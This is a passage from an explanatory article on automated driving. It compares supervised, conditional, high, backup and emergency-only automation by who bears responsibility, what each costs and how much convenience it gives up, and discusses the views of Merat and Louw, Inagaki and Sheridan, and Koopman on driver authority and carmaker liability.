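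Many cars already use another combination, supervised automation with emergency braking. Like other redundancy, the braking adds little when both systems fail together. In the San Antonio crash, neither Ford's cruise control nor its emergency braking responded to the stopped Honda.

### Responsibility, cost and convenience

The safest design in theory may be one that few people would buy, or one that leaves drivers responsible for mistakes they could not prevent.

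| Design | Who is usually responsible | Main costs | Loss of convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable supervised automation | Driver | Better sensors and software | The driver must watch throughout |
| Conditional automation | Carmaker while the car drives, if it accepts liability | Redundancy, testing and legal risk | Limited roads and speeds, with takeover requests |
| High automation | Carmaker or operator | The same, plus any remote staff | Limited area of operation |
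| Scheduled or forced return | Driver, with disputes likely just after a return | A timer or a driver monitor | Frequent interruptions |
| Backup automation | Driver, but unclear while the car has control | A driver monitor and automation that can take over at any time | The driver does most of the driving |
| Manual driving with emergency intervention | Driver, except perhaps after a false intervention | Sensors and brakes that many cars already have | The driver does all the routine driving |

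Merat and Louw distinguish responsibility (being accountable for a task) from authority (being allowed to take it over or hand it to someone else). They suggest giving people less authority to resume control after a long period of automation, and ask whether a car that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver. If the car refuses, the carmaker can hardly hold the driver responsible for what the car does next, and adaptive automation raises this problem every time it switches control.

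The law may lag behind the design. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic says drivers must have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a human must always be in control, even automatic emergency braking is not allowed.

Supervised automation leaves drivers responsible but gives them less influence over what happens. An article in Communications of the ACM compares it to working with a teammate who needs constant watching, and raises the question of when it would be easier to do the job alone. For many people the answer probably depends on the road. Supervising may be less tiring than driving in a long queue, but more stressful at a busy junction where the car might pull out at any moment.

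Responsibility for crashes also affects what carmakers build. Koopman warns that a company can call an advanced system Level 2 and so avoid US state laws that apply only from Level 3 upwards, while the driver takes the blame for crashes. The company then has less reason to pay for redundancy or a better driver monitor. When investigators attribute a crash to inattention, Koopman proposes asking whether the monitor detected the lapse and whether the car then reduced the risk, for example by slowing down. These questions would return part of the responsibility to the carmaker without requiring it to build a car that needs no driver.
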